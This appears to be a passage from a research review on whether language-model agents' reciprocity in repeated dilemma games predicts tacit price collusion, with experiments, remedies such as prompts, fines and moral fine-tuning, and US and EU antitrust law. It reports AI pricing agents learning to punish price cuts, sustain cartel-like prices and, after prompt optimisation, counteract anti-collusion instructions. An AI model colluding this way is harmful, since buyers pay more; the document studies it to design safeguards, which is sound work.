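When a game has more than two moves, researchers can see how severely an agent retaliates. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), each player chose a number, and profits were calculated as if two sellers were choosing how much to produce. Under the profit formula, joint profit was highest when both chose 3.75, and in the one-round equilibrium both chose 5.

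The experimenters forced one player to choose 5.625, its most profitable one-round deviation from 3.75. The agent responded with 5. A seller maximising current profit would have chosen about 4.69, so the agent's response was slightly more aggressive than ordinary competition and reduced its profit by less than 1 per cent.

When the other player dropped to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75. This is evidence that the agent forgives after a costly concession. To test whether it would forgive without one, the experimenters would have to return the other player to 3.75 instead.

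### A matched-payoff experiment

No study seems to have measured retaliation and forgiveness in the same repeated game described both neutrally and as a pricing decision. Affonso planned to vary the cover story but did not do so at scale, and Backmann and colleagues used business stories that didn't involve setting prices.

The missing experiment would describe the same dilemma in two ways. In the neutral version, two players choose option J or option F and earn 5, 3, 1 or 0 points. In the pricing version, two shops choose price J or price F and earn the same amounts as profit. Both prompts should state every payoff, set the same long-run goal and use the same layout. They should give each round a 10 per cent chance of being the last, so that the agent can't plan for a known final round.

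The dilemma and market versions need to match even in their payoff units, because Han and colleagues found that rescaling the payoffs can change how much models cooperate. The researcher should also write several paraphrases of each version, to check that models' behavior differs more between the two versions than between paraphrases of the same one.

Further versions could separate the effect of the pricing vocabulary from the effect of what it implies. Naming the options "high price" and "low price" might bring competition law into a model's reasoning. In Margolin's experiment, words such as "manipulation" or "collusion" appeared in Gemma's reasoning for 17 per cent of the neutral requests. A pricing story also implies that buyers lose when both sellers charge more. The researcher could test the effect of that harm with a neutral version in which other people lose points whenever both players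 cooperate.

The agent would then face four kinds of partner under each description.

| Partner | What to record |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | Cooperation after cooperation and after defection |
| Defects once, in round 3, and otherwise cooperates | Whether the agent retaliates, and how long it takes to cooperate again |
| Defects in every second round | Whether the agent keeps tolerating exploitation |
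| A copy of the agent | Opening moves and long-run cooperation |

A partner that defects only once can be used to tell whether an agent copies its partner's moves or keeps defecting in response. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, GPT-4 never cooperated again after such a partner defected.

The researcher should decide in advance how much a model's behavior can differ between descriptions and still count as consistent, such as by at most 10 percentage points. This limit should apply separately to the model's rates of cooperation after cooperation and after defection, and to its chance of retaliating against a single defection. Punishment should also last about as long under each description. A model that passes these tests but opens differently would respond the same way, though two copies of it could still settle into different outcomes.

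Finding no statistically significant difference between the two descriptions would not be enough to show that an agent behaves consistently. If the agent retaliates in about half of its games, 30 games under each description leave a margin of error of about 25 percentage points on the difference in retaliation rates. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 190 games under each description, not counting games that end before the agent can respond.

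If the model responds similarly to both descriptions, the researcher could add more prices while still stating the payoffs, and then hide the payoffs so that the model has to learn them. Adding prices can change the temptation to undercut, as it did in Werner's market. The researcher should therefore choose the new prices and profits so that grim trigger still needs a discount factor of 0.5 to sustain the high price.

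## Whether a reciprocity score predicts collusion

A company could test an AI agent in a dilemma game much more cheaply than in a simulated market. A high reciprocity score would be a sign that the agent can hold prices up by punishing rivals only if four things were true:

1. The score captures a conditional strategy, meaning that the agent bases its moves on what its partner did.
2. The agent uses the same strategy when it sets prices.
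3. In a market, that strategy includes credible punishment, which makes price cuts unprofitable and which the agent would actually carry out.
4. The punishment is what keeps the price high.

Small doubts about each of the four steps compound. If each step held for 80 per cent of the agents that passed the earlier ones, only 41 per cent of high scorers would pass all four.

Different experiments bear on different steps.

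| What has to be true | Evidence that bears on it | What it suggests so far |
|---|---|---|
| The score captures a conditional strategy | Games against partners that move at random or defect once | True of some models, but different strategies can get the same score |
| The strategy carries over to markets | The same agent in both settings, or the same payoffs with different wording | Little direct evidence, and wording often matters |
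| It includes credible punishment | Forced price cuts | Only one of the nine untrained agents that Tran and Yu tested punished a cut |
| Punishment holds the price up | Markets in which nobody punishes | Prices can stay high anyway |

A reciprocity score could also predict prices even if reciprocity doesn't affect them. If more capable models are better at both reciprocating and finding profitable prices, the score and the collusion index would rise together even if no seller ever punished another.

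### Equal scores, different outcomes

The reciprocity score depends only on the partner's last move, but many strategies also depend on the player's own last move. The table shows how six strategies would score against a partner that moves at random, and how often two copies of each would cooperate in the long run if neither made mistakes.

| Strategy | Reciprocity score | Cooperation between two copies |
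|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 100% |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 1 | 0% |
| Grim trigger | about 0 | 100% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0 | 100% |
| Always defect | 0 | 0% |
| Win-shift, lose-shift | −0.67 | 50% |

Kasberger and colleagues found the last strategy among Q-learning programs and named it. It cooperates only after a round in which both players defected, so two copies alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Against a random partner, it cooperates in a third of all rounds. It never cooperates after the partner has cooperated, and it cooperates two-thirds of the time after the partner has defected, because it also defected in two-thirds of those rounds. Its score is therefore −0.67.

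Sixty-four per cent of the programs learned this strategy when mutual cooperation paid 48 and the discount factor was 0.95. The next table combines the scores above with the mix of strategies that Kasberger and colleagues report at that discount factor. Strategies they couldn't classify count as 0.

| Reward for mutual cooperation | Programs' cooperation rate | Average reciprocity score |
|---|---|---|
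| 32 | 38% | 0.16 |
| 40 | 55% | 0.13 |
| 48 | 60% | −0.37 |

The programs cooperated most in the game where their average score was lowest. The unclassified strategies can't explain this, because even if all of them scored 1 in that game and −1 in the other two, its average would still be the lowest.

Punishment didn't sustain much of the cooperation in that game either. Two programs using win-shift, lose-shift average 36.5 points a round each, but either could average 37.5 by always defecting. They kept cooperating in every second round because they had not found a better strategy, much like sellers in spurious collusion.

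### Q-learning in a dilemma and in a market

Kasberger and colleagues gave their programs the same learning rate and amount of experimentation that Calvano and colleagues had used for pricing. They compared the programs with people in twelve versions of the dilemma, and ran new experiments with 240 participants where earlier data were missing. Each cell shows the cooperation rate of people, then of programs.

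| Discount factor | Reward of 32 | Reward of 40 | Reward of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8%, 0% | 21%, 0% | 45%, 3% |
| 0.75 | 19%, 0% | 60%, 0.4% | 68%, 31% |
| 0.90 | 36%, 9% | 80%, 39% | 89%, 66% |
| 0.95 | 52%, 38% | 83%, 55% | 88%, 60% |

People cooperated more than the programs in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. In the four versions with the highest rewards and discount factors, between 83 and 95 per cent of people played tit-for-tat, grim trigger or a close variant. The programs sometimes learned tit-for-tat, but they more often learned either win-stay, lose-shift or win-shift, lose-shift, and they almost never learned grim trigger.

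The programs avoided grim trigger only when they always faced the same partner. When Kasberger and colleagues let programs change partners within groups of ten, as people do in these experiments, win-shift, lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Cooperation stayed below 10 per cent except in the two most favourable games. The partners an agent trains with can therefore change its strategy and its results.

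Werner found that Q-learning programs were better than people at keeping prices high in two-seller markets, although the dilemmas alone might suggest the opposite. People played three games in a row, each against someone new, and the table shows the average market price in each. The competitive benchmark is 1 and the monopoly price is 4.

| Sellers | People, first game | People, second game | People, third game | Programs |
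|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.97 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 1.95 | 2.40 | 2.26 |

With three sellers, the programs did better than beginners but no better than people in their third game. With two sellers, the programs still did better than experienced people, even when Werner doubled the number of games people played.

The dilemma with a reward of 40 matches Werner's two-seller market particularly well. In both, grim trigger requires a discount factor of at least 0.40, and both studies used 0.95. The comparison below uses the collusion index for both sets of results.

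| | People | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma with a reward of 40 | about 0.8 | about 0.5 |
| Market with two sellers | 0.61 in the third game | 0.99 |

The reversal suggests that cooperation in a dilemma can predict prices poorly even when the incentive to cheat is similar. This evidence is weak because the studies differ in several other ways.

The most important difference may be how much the programs experimented. In the standard setting of Kasberger and colleagues, a program tries each entry in its table about 20 times by pure chance. When they raised this to 1,000, the programs' cooperation in the matched dilemma rose from 55 to 85 per cent, slightly above the rate for people. By the same measure, Werner's programs tried each entry roughly 100,000 times. More experimentation alone might therefore explain the reversal. But with a reward of 32 and the same discount factor, more experimentation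 reduced cooperation from 38 to 8 per cent.

Werner also chose the learning settings as a company might, looking for a program that made good profits and was hard to exploit. The results were similar across a wide range of settings, but even the programs that experimented least tried each entry more than 50 times.

The people also played different numbers of games, up to 15 in the new dilemma experiments and three in Werner's main experiment. Werner's participants knew they were setting prices, and describing the game as price setting made people cooperate less in Engel and Rand's experiment. Q-learning programs don't receive that description, so the wording could have lowered only the human results. The 27-percentage-point gap in the matched dilemma is also uncertain. It was not statistically significant because the programs' results varied so much between runs.

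Even a perfect comparison of this kind couldn't show whether a strategy carries over from the dilemma to the market. Each program was trained from scratch on one game, so the comparison is between separate programs that share a learning method. Language models are better suited to the question because the same trained model can play both games.

### A good colluder with a score of zero

Werner picked the best-performing program to play against people, and its strategy was a form of win-stay, lose-shift. It charged 4 if all sellers had charged 4 or all had charged 1 in the previous round. Otherwise it charged 1. All 100 of the best two-seller programs had learned exactly this strategy.

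Two copies of a win-stay, lose-shift strategy charge the monopoly price of 4 forever. A rival that cuts its price to 3 earns 180 that round instead of 120, but both sellers then charge 1 and earn 30 each before returning to 4. Repeating the cut earns an average of 105 a round, less than the 120 from keeping the price at 4, so the strategy punishes price cuts effectively. Yet its reciprocity score would be 0 against a rival that randomly charged 4 or 1, as it would be for any other win-stay, lose-shift player.

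Of the two-seller runs with the same learning settings, 81 per cent ended with strategies that made price cuts unprofitable. The other 19 per cent must also have had high prices, or the overall average could not have been so close to 4. So punishment probably explains most of these high prices, but not all.

The program was much less successful with people. One person and one program averaged a price of 2.61, not significantly different from the 2.48 that two people averaged over their three games. In three-seller markets, replacing one person with a program lowered the average price from 1.86 to 1.32, though the difference was only weakly significant. So a strategy that colludes almost perfectly with its own copy can make a market more competitive when its partners don't understand or follow it.

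### Two language models measured in both settings

Affonso's 38 games include auctions and bargaining but no pricing market, and Lee ran markets but no dilemmas. Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, so we can compare their results for those two models. The market results come from markets with four copies of the same model, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

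| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation after cooperation | 68.5% | 2.1% |
| Cooperation after defection | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| Reciprocity score | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Collusion index | 0.79 | −0.15 |
| Average price | 1.91 | 2.62 |
| Settled runs | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reasoning in the dilemmas | Off | Listed as off, but effort level not stated |
| Reasoning in the market | Off | Lowest available level |

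The settings match well for Claude Haiku 4.5 but may not for GPT-5 Nano, because Affonso doesn't say how much reasoning effort the model used. The dilemmas also had an announced end, usually after ten rounds, while Lee's markets ran much longer and the sellers didn't know when the markets would end.

The table covers only two models, too few to show whether reciprocity predicts collusion. The model with the higher reciprocity score also has the higher collusion index, but this would happen half the time even if the two measures were unrelated. The correlation doesn't add evidence, because any two points lie on a straight line and so two models always give a perfect correlation, positive or negative.

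The correlation also depends on how you measure collusion. Lee calculates a second index from prices instead of profits, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 0.80 on this index and GPT-5 Nano scores 1.78, which changes the correlation from perfectly positive to perfectly negative.

GPT-5 Nano earned low profits because its prices usually drifted so high that most buyers left, not because of competition. None of its runs ended near the competitive price. On average, buyers were worse off with GPT-5 Nano than with four Claude sellers, so a regulator who used the reciprocity score to choose the safer model would have picked the one that harmed buyers more.

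The two models also differ in size, developer and probably general ability. Lee found that the GPT-5 Nano agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near their rivals' prices and adjust when the gap grew too wide. An agent like that could fail to collude because it can't work out which prices are profitable, regardless of how willing it is to cooperate.

The comparison can't be extended directly to the other two developers in Lee's study, because Lee used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek Flash, while Affonso tested other Gemini and DeepSeek models. With Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3 as substitutes, the four reciprocity scores would be 0.83, 0.63, 0.46 and 0.01, and the matching collusion indices 0.72, 0.79, 0.24 and −0.15. The relationship looks strong, but two unrelated rankings of four models would agree at least this well one time in six. The result also depends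 on the choice of substitute, because the Gemini models in Affonso's study have scores ranging from 0.06 to 0.83.

### One model, many levels of collusion

A model's collusion index changes with its rivals, which limits how well any single score could predict collusion. These are the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Lee's markets.

| Other sellers in the market | Claude sellers' collusion index |
|---|---|
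| Three more Claude | 0.79 |
| One more Claude, two Gemini | 0.95 |
| One more Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.27 |
| One more Claude, two GPT | 0.25 |
| One each of Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT | 0.16 |

Claude's best and worst results differ by 0.79, nearly as much as the 0.94 difference between four Claude sellers and four GPT sellers. A useful prediction would have to account for the rivals' strategies as well as the agent's own.

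The price responses in these markets don't clearly follow the reciprocity scores either. Claude sellers were more likely than GPT sellers to respond to a new undercut by cutting their price in the first 30 periods, but less likely afterwards. The later difference is weak evidence about punishment, because GPT sellers changed their prices often anyway.

Affonso's other games give some indirect evidence on whether a model behaves similarly across economic settings. Models from the same developer tended to resemble one another in both cooperation and trust. But models that cooperated more in the dilemmas did not demand less in bargaining. Llama 3.3 70B, the model that cooperated more after defection than after cooperation, scored 0.59 on an index of trusting behaviour, slightly above the average of 0.57 for Anthropic's models. If reciprocity in a dilemma is only loosely connected to bargaining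 and trust, we should not assume that it is closely connected to pricing.

In an earlier version of their study, Kasberger and colleagues had an early GPT-3.5 model play repeated dilemmas and found that its cooperation didn't respond to the reward or the discount factor. This suggests that dilemma scores may not reflect strategic thinking. Such a model might score well for reciprocity by copying its partner's moves, even if its choices don't depend on whether punishment is strong enough to deter anyone. Newer models may do better.

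### Designing a test that could settle the question

A good test would measure the same models in dilemmas and in markets, with enough detail to show where the inference breaks down.

The researcher should replace the single reciprocity score with four cooperation rates, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. These rates would distinguish tit-for-tat from win-stay, lose-shift. The test should also measure opening moves, retaliation and forgiveness, as the matched-payoff experiment does. The researcher should then repeat the dilemma games with a lower reward and fewer expected rounds to see whether the model's choices reflect incentives.

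**Markets.** Each model should sell alongside copies of itself and alongside a fixed set of other sellers, so that its results don't depend only on those copies. Once prices have settled, the researcher should apply the forced-deviation test to each seller in turn, using both price rises and price cuts. The main measure would be the change in the seller's discounted profit after a cut. The researcher should also record prices and buyers' losses, because profit alone would make GPT-5 Nano look competitive.

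To test whether the threat of punishment keeps the price high, the researcher could replace a settled agent's rivals with programs that never change their prices, then make the agent cut its price for several periods. The agent's profit would rise, and no rival would respond. If the agent had kept its price high to avoid retaliation, it should now keep it lower once it can choose again. If it returns to the old price, either avoiding retaliation wasn't the reason or the agent hasn't learned from the experience.

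**General ability.** Two simpler tasks could separate those explanations. In one, the model is the only seller and has to find the monopoly price. In the other, it has to find the most profitable response to a rival whose price never changes. A model that fails these tasks may set strange prices in any market. The analysis should therefore compare models that do similarly well on them, to see whether reciprocity still predicts collusion.

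The weaker the correlation between reciprocity scores and collusion, the more models a study needs to detect it. For each size of correlation, the table gives the approximate number of models needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

| True correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 85 |

These figures assume that the models are independent, but models from one developer often behave alike. Affonso's 25 models came from seven developers, so they could carry little more information than seven independent ones. The researcher should therefore fit the prediction on the models from all developers but one, test it on the models from the remaining developer, and repeat this for each developer.

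The experiment would take a manageable number of model calls. Twenty runs with four copies of one model, on the scale of Lee's experiment, take 16,000 calls. Thirty models would take 480,000, compared with 176,000 in Lee's original study. The mixed markets and forced price cuts would add more.

The results would show which part of the inference fails. If models that retaliate in dilemmas also make forced price cuts unprofitable but don't charge higher prices, their strategy carries over to the market but isn't enough to produce collusion. GPT-5.2 may be an example, since it matched forced cuts in Tran and Yu's experiment but seldom reached a cartel-like outcome. If opening moves predicted prices better than retaliation did, models would differ mainly in how readily they start to collude, and their ability to enforce high prices would matter less.

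The reciprocity score should also predict collusion better than a more direct test, such as a short simulated market. In Lee's markets with four copies of one model, the runs with the most collusion in periods 51 to 100 usually still had the most in periods 151 to 200. The rank correlation between the two was 0.98 for Claude, 0.96 for GPT, 0.81 for Gemini and 0.79 for DeepSeek. A company that knows which market its agent will enter could probably learn more from simulating 100 periods of that market than from any number of dilemmas. The reciprocity score would be most useful if it predicted behaviour across many markets that the company hasn't simulated.

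## Keeping useful reciprocity while preventing cartel punishment

An agent that never retaliates is easy to exploit. In Axelrod's dilemma, an agent has to retaliate against at least two-thirds of defections to deter even a very patient partner. But the two-seller market in the first section has the same payoffs, so an agent that retaliates this often would also deter a rival from lowering its price. No single rate of retaliation can both protect the agent in the dilemma and leave its rival free to compete in the market.

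Lowering your price when a rival does is part of ordinary competition, so ignoring price cuts isn't a solution either. A seller that kept its price high whatever its rivals did would punish nobody, but its customers would pay more. A remedy therefore has to make the agent consider who else is affected, or change the market so that retaliation no longer keeps prices high.

### Telling agents not to collude

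The easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Keppo and colleagues tested this in the two-seller market where each unit costs 1 and the competitive price is 1.47. They told GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion but didn't say how. The table shows average prices over five runs.

| Pair of sellers | No instruction | Told to avoid collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| One patient, one impatient | 2.00 | 1.05 |
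| One with less data about its rival | 2.09 | 1.44 |
| Both impatient | 1.05 | 1.03 |

The instruction clearly helped buyers, but it didn't make the agents good competitors. By the demand formula, two sellers charging 1.04 each earn about 0.022 per period, a tenth of the competitive profit. Either could have more than tripled its profit by raising only its own price to 1.33. The agents seem to have treated any profitable price as suspect. Keppo and colleagues doubt that companies would want to use such a prompt, or that regulators could check whether they had.

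A more detailed prohibition failed in a different kind of market. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of firms that chose how much to make of two products. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival had the opposite costs. Such firms can collude by dividing the market, so that each makes only the product that costs it less.

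Under the study's demand formula, a firm in the one-round equilibrium makes seven units of the product that costs it less to make for every four of the other, and both products sell for about 63. If the firms divide the market completely, the price rises to 70 and each earns about 25 per cent more. A firm could then gain another 11 per cent for one round by making its rival's product again. Grim trigger would deter this at a discount factor of 0.36 or more.

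The prohibition forbade agents to coordinate output, divide the market or restrict production to raise prices. In a third condition, the researchers replaced the prohibition with a monitoring program that could fine firms. They scored market division from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| Firms | No rule | Prohibition in the prompt | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
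| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| Average, including mixed pairs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

GPT-5 Mini appears in both studies, so the choice of model can't fully explain why one instruction worked and the other didn't. A more likely reason is that a seller who sets one price can see that obeying means charging less, whereas a firm with two products has to work out how much of each a competitive firm would make. The prohibition also told agents to maximise their own profit, and concentrating on the product they make more cheaply looks like a sensible way to do that.

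The two studies also measured different outcomes. A firm that flooded the market with its cheaper product would lower the price but could still score high on market division. To settle the question, researchers would have to test both instructions in both markets and record prices in each.

Garra found that a warning that the market was monitored reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's collusion index from 0.57 to 0.24 under Fish and colleagues' profit prompt, but prices stayed above the competitive level in six of seven runs.

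Companies might also unintentionally weaken an anti-collusion instruction. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers repeatedly rewrote pricing agents' prompts to increase profit. The rewritten prompts included advice on keeping a stable discount relative to rivals and avoiding ties. Prices became more stable, profits moved closer to the monopoly level, and the effect carried over to new market configurations. If the instruction lowers profit, this kind of search could favour prompts that counteract it.

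### Fines, damages and an extra seller

The monitoring program that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used applied fixed rules to production figures, rather than using a language model, to identify firms that changed output together, stopped varying it or specialised too much. A suspected firm first received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and in rare cases a suspension. Firms could earn credits towards lower fines by making a more even mix of products.

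These fines were large compared with the gain from collusion. The gain from complete market division equals about 20 per cent of a firm's collusive profit, so a firm that paid even the lowest fine in at least 57 per cent of rounds would lose the whole gain. The program issued 427 fines over 90 runs, and the share of runs with severe market division fell from 50 to 6 per cent.

That is good evidence that agents respond to penalties, but weaker evidence that buyers benefited. The program penalised the same concentration and specialisation that the researchers used to measure collusion, and its notices told firms to diversify. The firms' profits fell by 16 per cent, but part of that fall was the fines. The experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices, which were much more specific than the written prohibition.

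Fixed rules can also penalise honest competitors. A fined firm couldn't return to good standing while concentration was above a limit equivalent to one firm making about 77 per cent of a product. If the higher unit cost had been 60 instead of 50, the low-cost firm would have made 80 per cent of the product under ordinary competition.

Garra based a penalty on prices instead. The simulated regulator kept a running total of how much each firm had overcharged and deducted part of it from the firm's profit. The deduction grew with the chance of detection, which rose with the market price. The agents saw only their reduced profits, and their plans never clearly showed that they had noticed a regulator. In another condition, a third seller charged random prices around the old competitive level.

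The table gives the collusion index for each remedy over seven runs, calculated from prices instead of profits. For the remedy that adds a seller, the index uses the lower competitive price of the larger market.

| Remedy | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Extra seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

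Damages brought prices close to the competitive level while taking less than 5 per cent of profit on average in the last 50 periods. But the regulator in the simulation needed to know the competitive price, which is hard to determine in a real market because costs and demand keep changing. Real penalties also usually arrive years later in a single sum, so an agent may not connect them with the prices that caused them.

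The extra seller lowered prices the most, but part of that effect is ordinary competition from another shop. Someone would also have to run the shop and bear any losses. Because there were only seven runs of one model, the ranking of the remedies is less certain than the finding that high prices can respond to incentives.

Damages and new competition have an advantage over remedies aimed at retaliation because they don't depend on why prices are high. They could also discipline sellers who have stopped looking for a better price, as in the markets where no seller punishes another.

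### Training on moral preferences

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, first released in July 2025, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to follow particular preferences instead of describing them in the prompt. They trained two versions, each on 400 worked examples of a dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying. The self-interested version learned to maximise its own expected payoff. The moral version learned to weigh that payoff equally with what it would earn if the other player followed the same strategy.

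The researchers then paired copies of each version and had them set prices under Fish and colleagues' two prompts. The table shows average prices in the last 20 rounds of three runs. The competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93.

| Sellers | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested version | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral version | 1.64 | 1.44 |

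The moral version charged the least, but the theory behind its training predicts the opposite. A seller who asks what would happen if its rival did the same should favour the monopoly price, because both sellers earn the most there. If the seller weighs this concern equally with its own profit, the demand formula implies a price of about 1.71 even when the sellers meet only once, compared with 1.47 for two self-interested sellers.

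Lu and colleagues think the moral version's low prices fit a preference for conduct that everyone could adopt. That argument works only if "everyone" includes buyers, and the training examples never included buyers' losses. The model may have connected moral language with fairness to customers, or the training may have changed its pricing in some unrelated way. The self-interested version also charged less than the original model, so about half of the price drop under the profit prompt may have had nothing to do with morality.

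This makes the method hard to rely on. Training an agent to be a better partner could lower prices, as happened here, or it could lead the agent to treat its fellow sellers as the partners it should help. Training examples that include a harmed third party would more directly teach the difference between cooperation and collusion.

### Changing what sellers see and whom they face

Regulators could also make price cuts harder to detect. When Keppo and colleagues gave one of two GPT-5-mini sellers less data about its rival, the markup fell from 57 to 42 per cent, a proportionally much smaller drop than with DeepSeek. The original price was so far above the monopoly level that the reduction probably helped the sellers too. By the demand formula, their collusion index would rise from about 0.14 to 0.83 if both charged the new average price.

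Limits on data are easiest to enforce when the data is private. A shop can't show prices to customers on its website while hiding them from a rival's software. Hiding prices could also keep a seller from noticing and matching a rival's discount. Courthoud found that some Q-learning programs keep prices high even without seeing their rivals' prices.

An online marketplace could instead reward price cuts by showing the cheapest sellers first. Keppo and colleagues cite Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), who found that a platform can destabilise collusion by steering buyers towards cheaper sellers. Suppose extra visibility raises a lone undercutter's payoff from 5 to 9 in the two-price game, while both sellers still earn 3 each at the high price and 1 each at the low one. Under the incentive condition, the minimum discount factor that grim trigger needs to sustain the high price then rises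 from 0.50 to (9 − 3) ÷ (9 − 1) = 0.75.

This makes retaliation less effective without forbidding it. But sellers with a discount factor close to 1 could still collude, and an agent that never tries a lower price would never discover the reward. A platform that takes a percentage of every sale may also have little reason to push prices down.

Another proposal is to encourage sellers to use different pricing systems. Keppo and colleagues paired a DeepSeek seller with a Q-learning program that had already trained against a copy of itself. After 1,000 periods, the lower of the two prices was on average 2 per cent above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning, and 8 per cent above if it was still learning. The language model tried to keep prices stable, but the program never stopped changing its own.

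Using language models from different developers is much less reliable. Lee found no significant difference in collusion between mixed and single-model markets overall. Only the market with one seller from each of four developers was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found about as much market division between different models as between copies of the same one. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two DeepSeek models of different sizes still charged 21 per cent above the competitive price, though they took more than twice as long to settle as two models of the same size.

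Some evidence from real markets suggests that it matters whether all sellers automate. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), in which margins in two-station markets rose after both stations adopted pricing software but not when only one did. Still, requiring sellers to use different software would be risky. In the proof by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, prices stayed high because the two sellers used different kinds of program.

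### What the law forbids

In the United States, retaliation alone doesn't prove an illegal agreement under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court ruled in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) that parallel conduct does not by itself establish an agreement. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), it described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". A stricter rule would be difficult partly because courts would have to decide what sellers should do instead. A court that ordered them to ignore their rivals' prices would also stop them from matching discounts.

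The main American case on pricing software concerns shared information. In August 2024 the Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that the software used private lease data from landlords to recommend rents to their competitors. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would bar the software from using competitors' private data when it recommends rents. RealPage could train its models on such data only if the data were at least 12 months old, and would have to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts.

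Keppo and colleagues see their experiment on unequal data as support for this approach. The experiment is an imperfect match because its less-informed seller lost access to its rival's past prices, which real sellers often post publicly. The RealPage settlement would not stop an agent from reading rivals' advertisements and responding to every price cut.

Sharing a supplier is not enough to break the law either. Hotel guests sued several Las Vegas hotels for using the same pricing software, but in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025) a federal appeals court held that the hotels' separate licences for the software did not restrain trade under Section 1.

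Some states have gone further. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 restricts software that coordinates rents among landlords. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry and forbids companies to use or distribute a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or to coerce others into adopting its recommended prices. It also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because the complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. But the law still requires a conspiracy or coercion, so it probably wouldn't reach two companies whose agents separately learned to punish price cuts.

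European Union law is similar on this point. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", a broader category in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation. Firms may still adapt independently to what their rivals do. In its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm can't escape liability for illegal pricing by blaming its algorithm. This rule makes firms responsible for their agents' conduct, but it doesn't settle whether tacit retaliation is illegal.

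A law that covered tacit collusion would have to decide which seller to penalise. In Lee's markets where Gemini and DeepSeek both sold, a penalty for leading price increases would fall mainly on Gemini, although DeepSeek profited more.

### Retaliating only when no outsider is harmed

An agent could try to tell the two uses of retaliation apart by considering anyone who is affected by the game but isn't playing it. It would retaliate against a colleague who stopped returning favours, but not against a shop that lowered its prices.

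An agent following this rule has to consider both its retaliation and the cooperation that the retaliation protects. If it asked only whether the retaliation would harm anyone else, it would go ahead in a market, where the retaliation is a price cut that buyers welcome. The harm comes later, when the threat of another price war keeps prices high.

| Situation | Outsiders while both cooperate | Outsiders during retaliation |
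|---|---|---|
| Two colleagues trade favours | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Two shops keep prices high | Pay more | Pay less |
| Two AI companies protect users' privacy | Benefit | Lose privacy |

The third case comes from one of the stories that Backmann and colleagues gave to language models. Cooperation is worth protecting in this case, but an agent that retaliated in kind would violate the privacy of its own users. An agent that cares about outsiders should look for another response, such as a complaint or a contractual penalty.

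To apply the rule, the agent has to know who the outsiders are and how they would fare without the cooperation. That is difficult even for a seller that sees every price, because a high price can reflect high costs rather than collusion. Most reciprocity tests use neutral dilemmas that give the agent no information about outsiders, so they can't show whether it would follow the rule.

A seller may not need to judge harm each time if it follows the simpler rule of charging whatever price earns the most this period, given its rival's last price. This rule lets it respond to a discount but not punish one, so it can't help sustain a high price. If both sellers in the two-firm market follow the rule and start at 1.81, each would cut its price to about 1.62, then to about 1.54, and continue down to the competitive price of 1.47.

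One drawback of the rule is that it would forbid an introductory discount that is profitable only when customers return. It also doesn't guarantee competitive prices. A patient rival can keep its price high and let the rule-follower charge slightly less, much as the patient sellers did with impatient ones in the DeepSeek experiments.

A rival might sell below cost to drive you out of business, planning to raise its price afterwards. Buyers gain from this predatory pricing now but may lose later, so retaliation could protect them. Under *Brooke Group*, a plaintiff claiming predatory pricing must show that the price was below a suitable measure of the rival's costs and that the rival was likely to recover its losses later. A pricing agent would rarely have the rival's cost data or be able to predict whether other sellers would enter the market.

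The simpler rule at least gives the agent a safe response to a rival that prices below cost. If the rival charges 0.90 in the two-firm market, where each unit costs 1, the agent earns the most by charging about 1.30. Its profit would be about 0.05 per period, which is less than a quarter of the competitive level but better than selling at a loss. If that doesn't cover the firm's rent and wages, a person should decide whether to fight the price cut or complain to the authorities, because an agent that could call any discount that hurt its profits predatory would have an excuse to punish ordinary competition.

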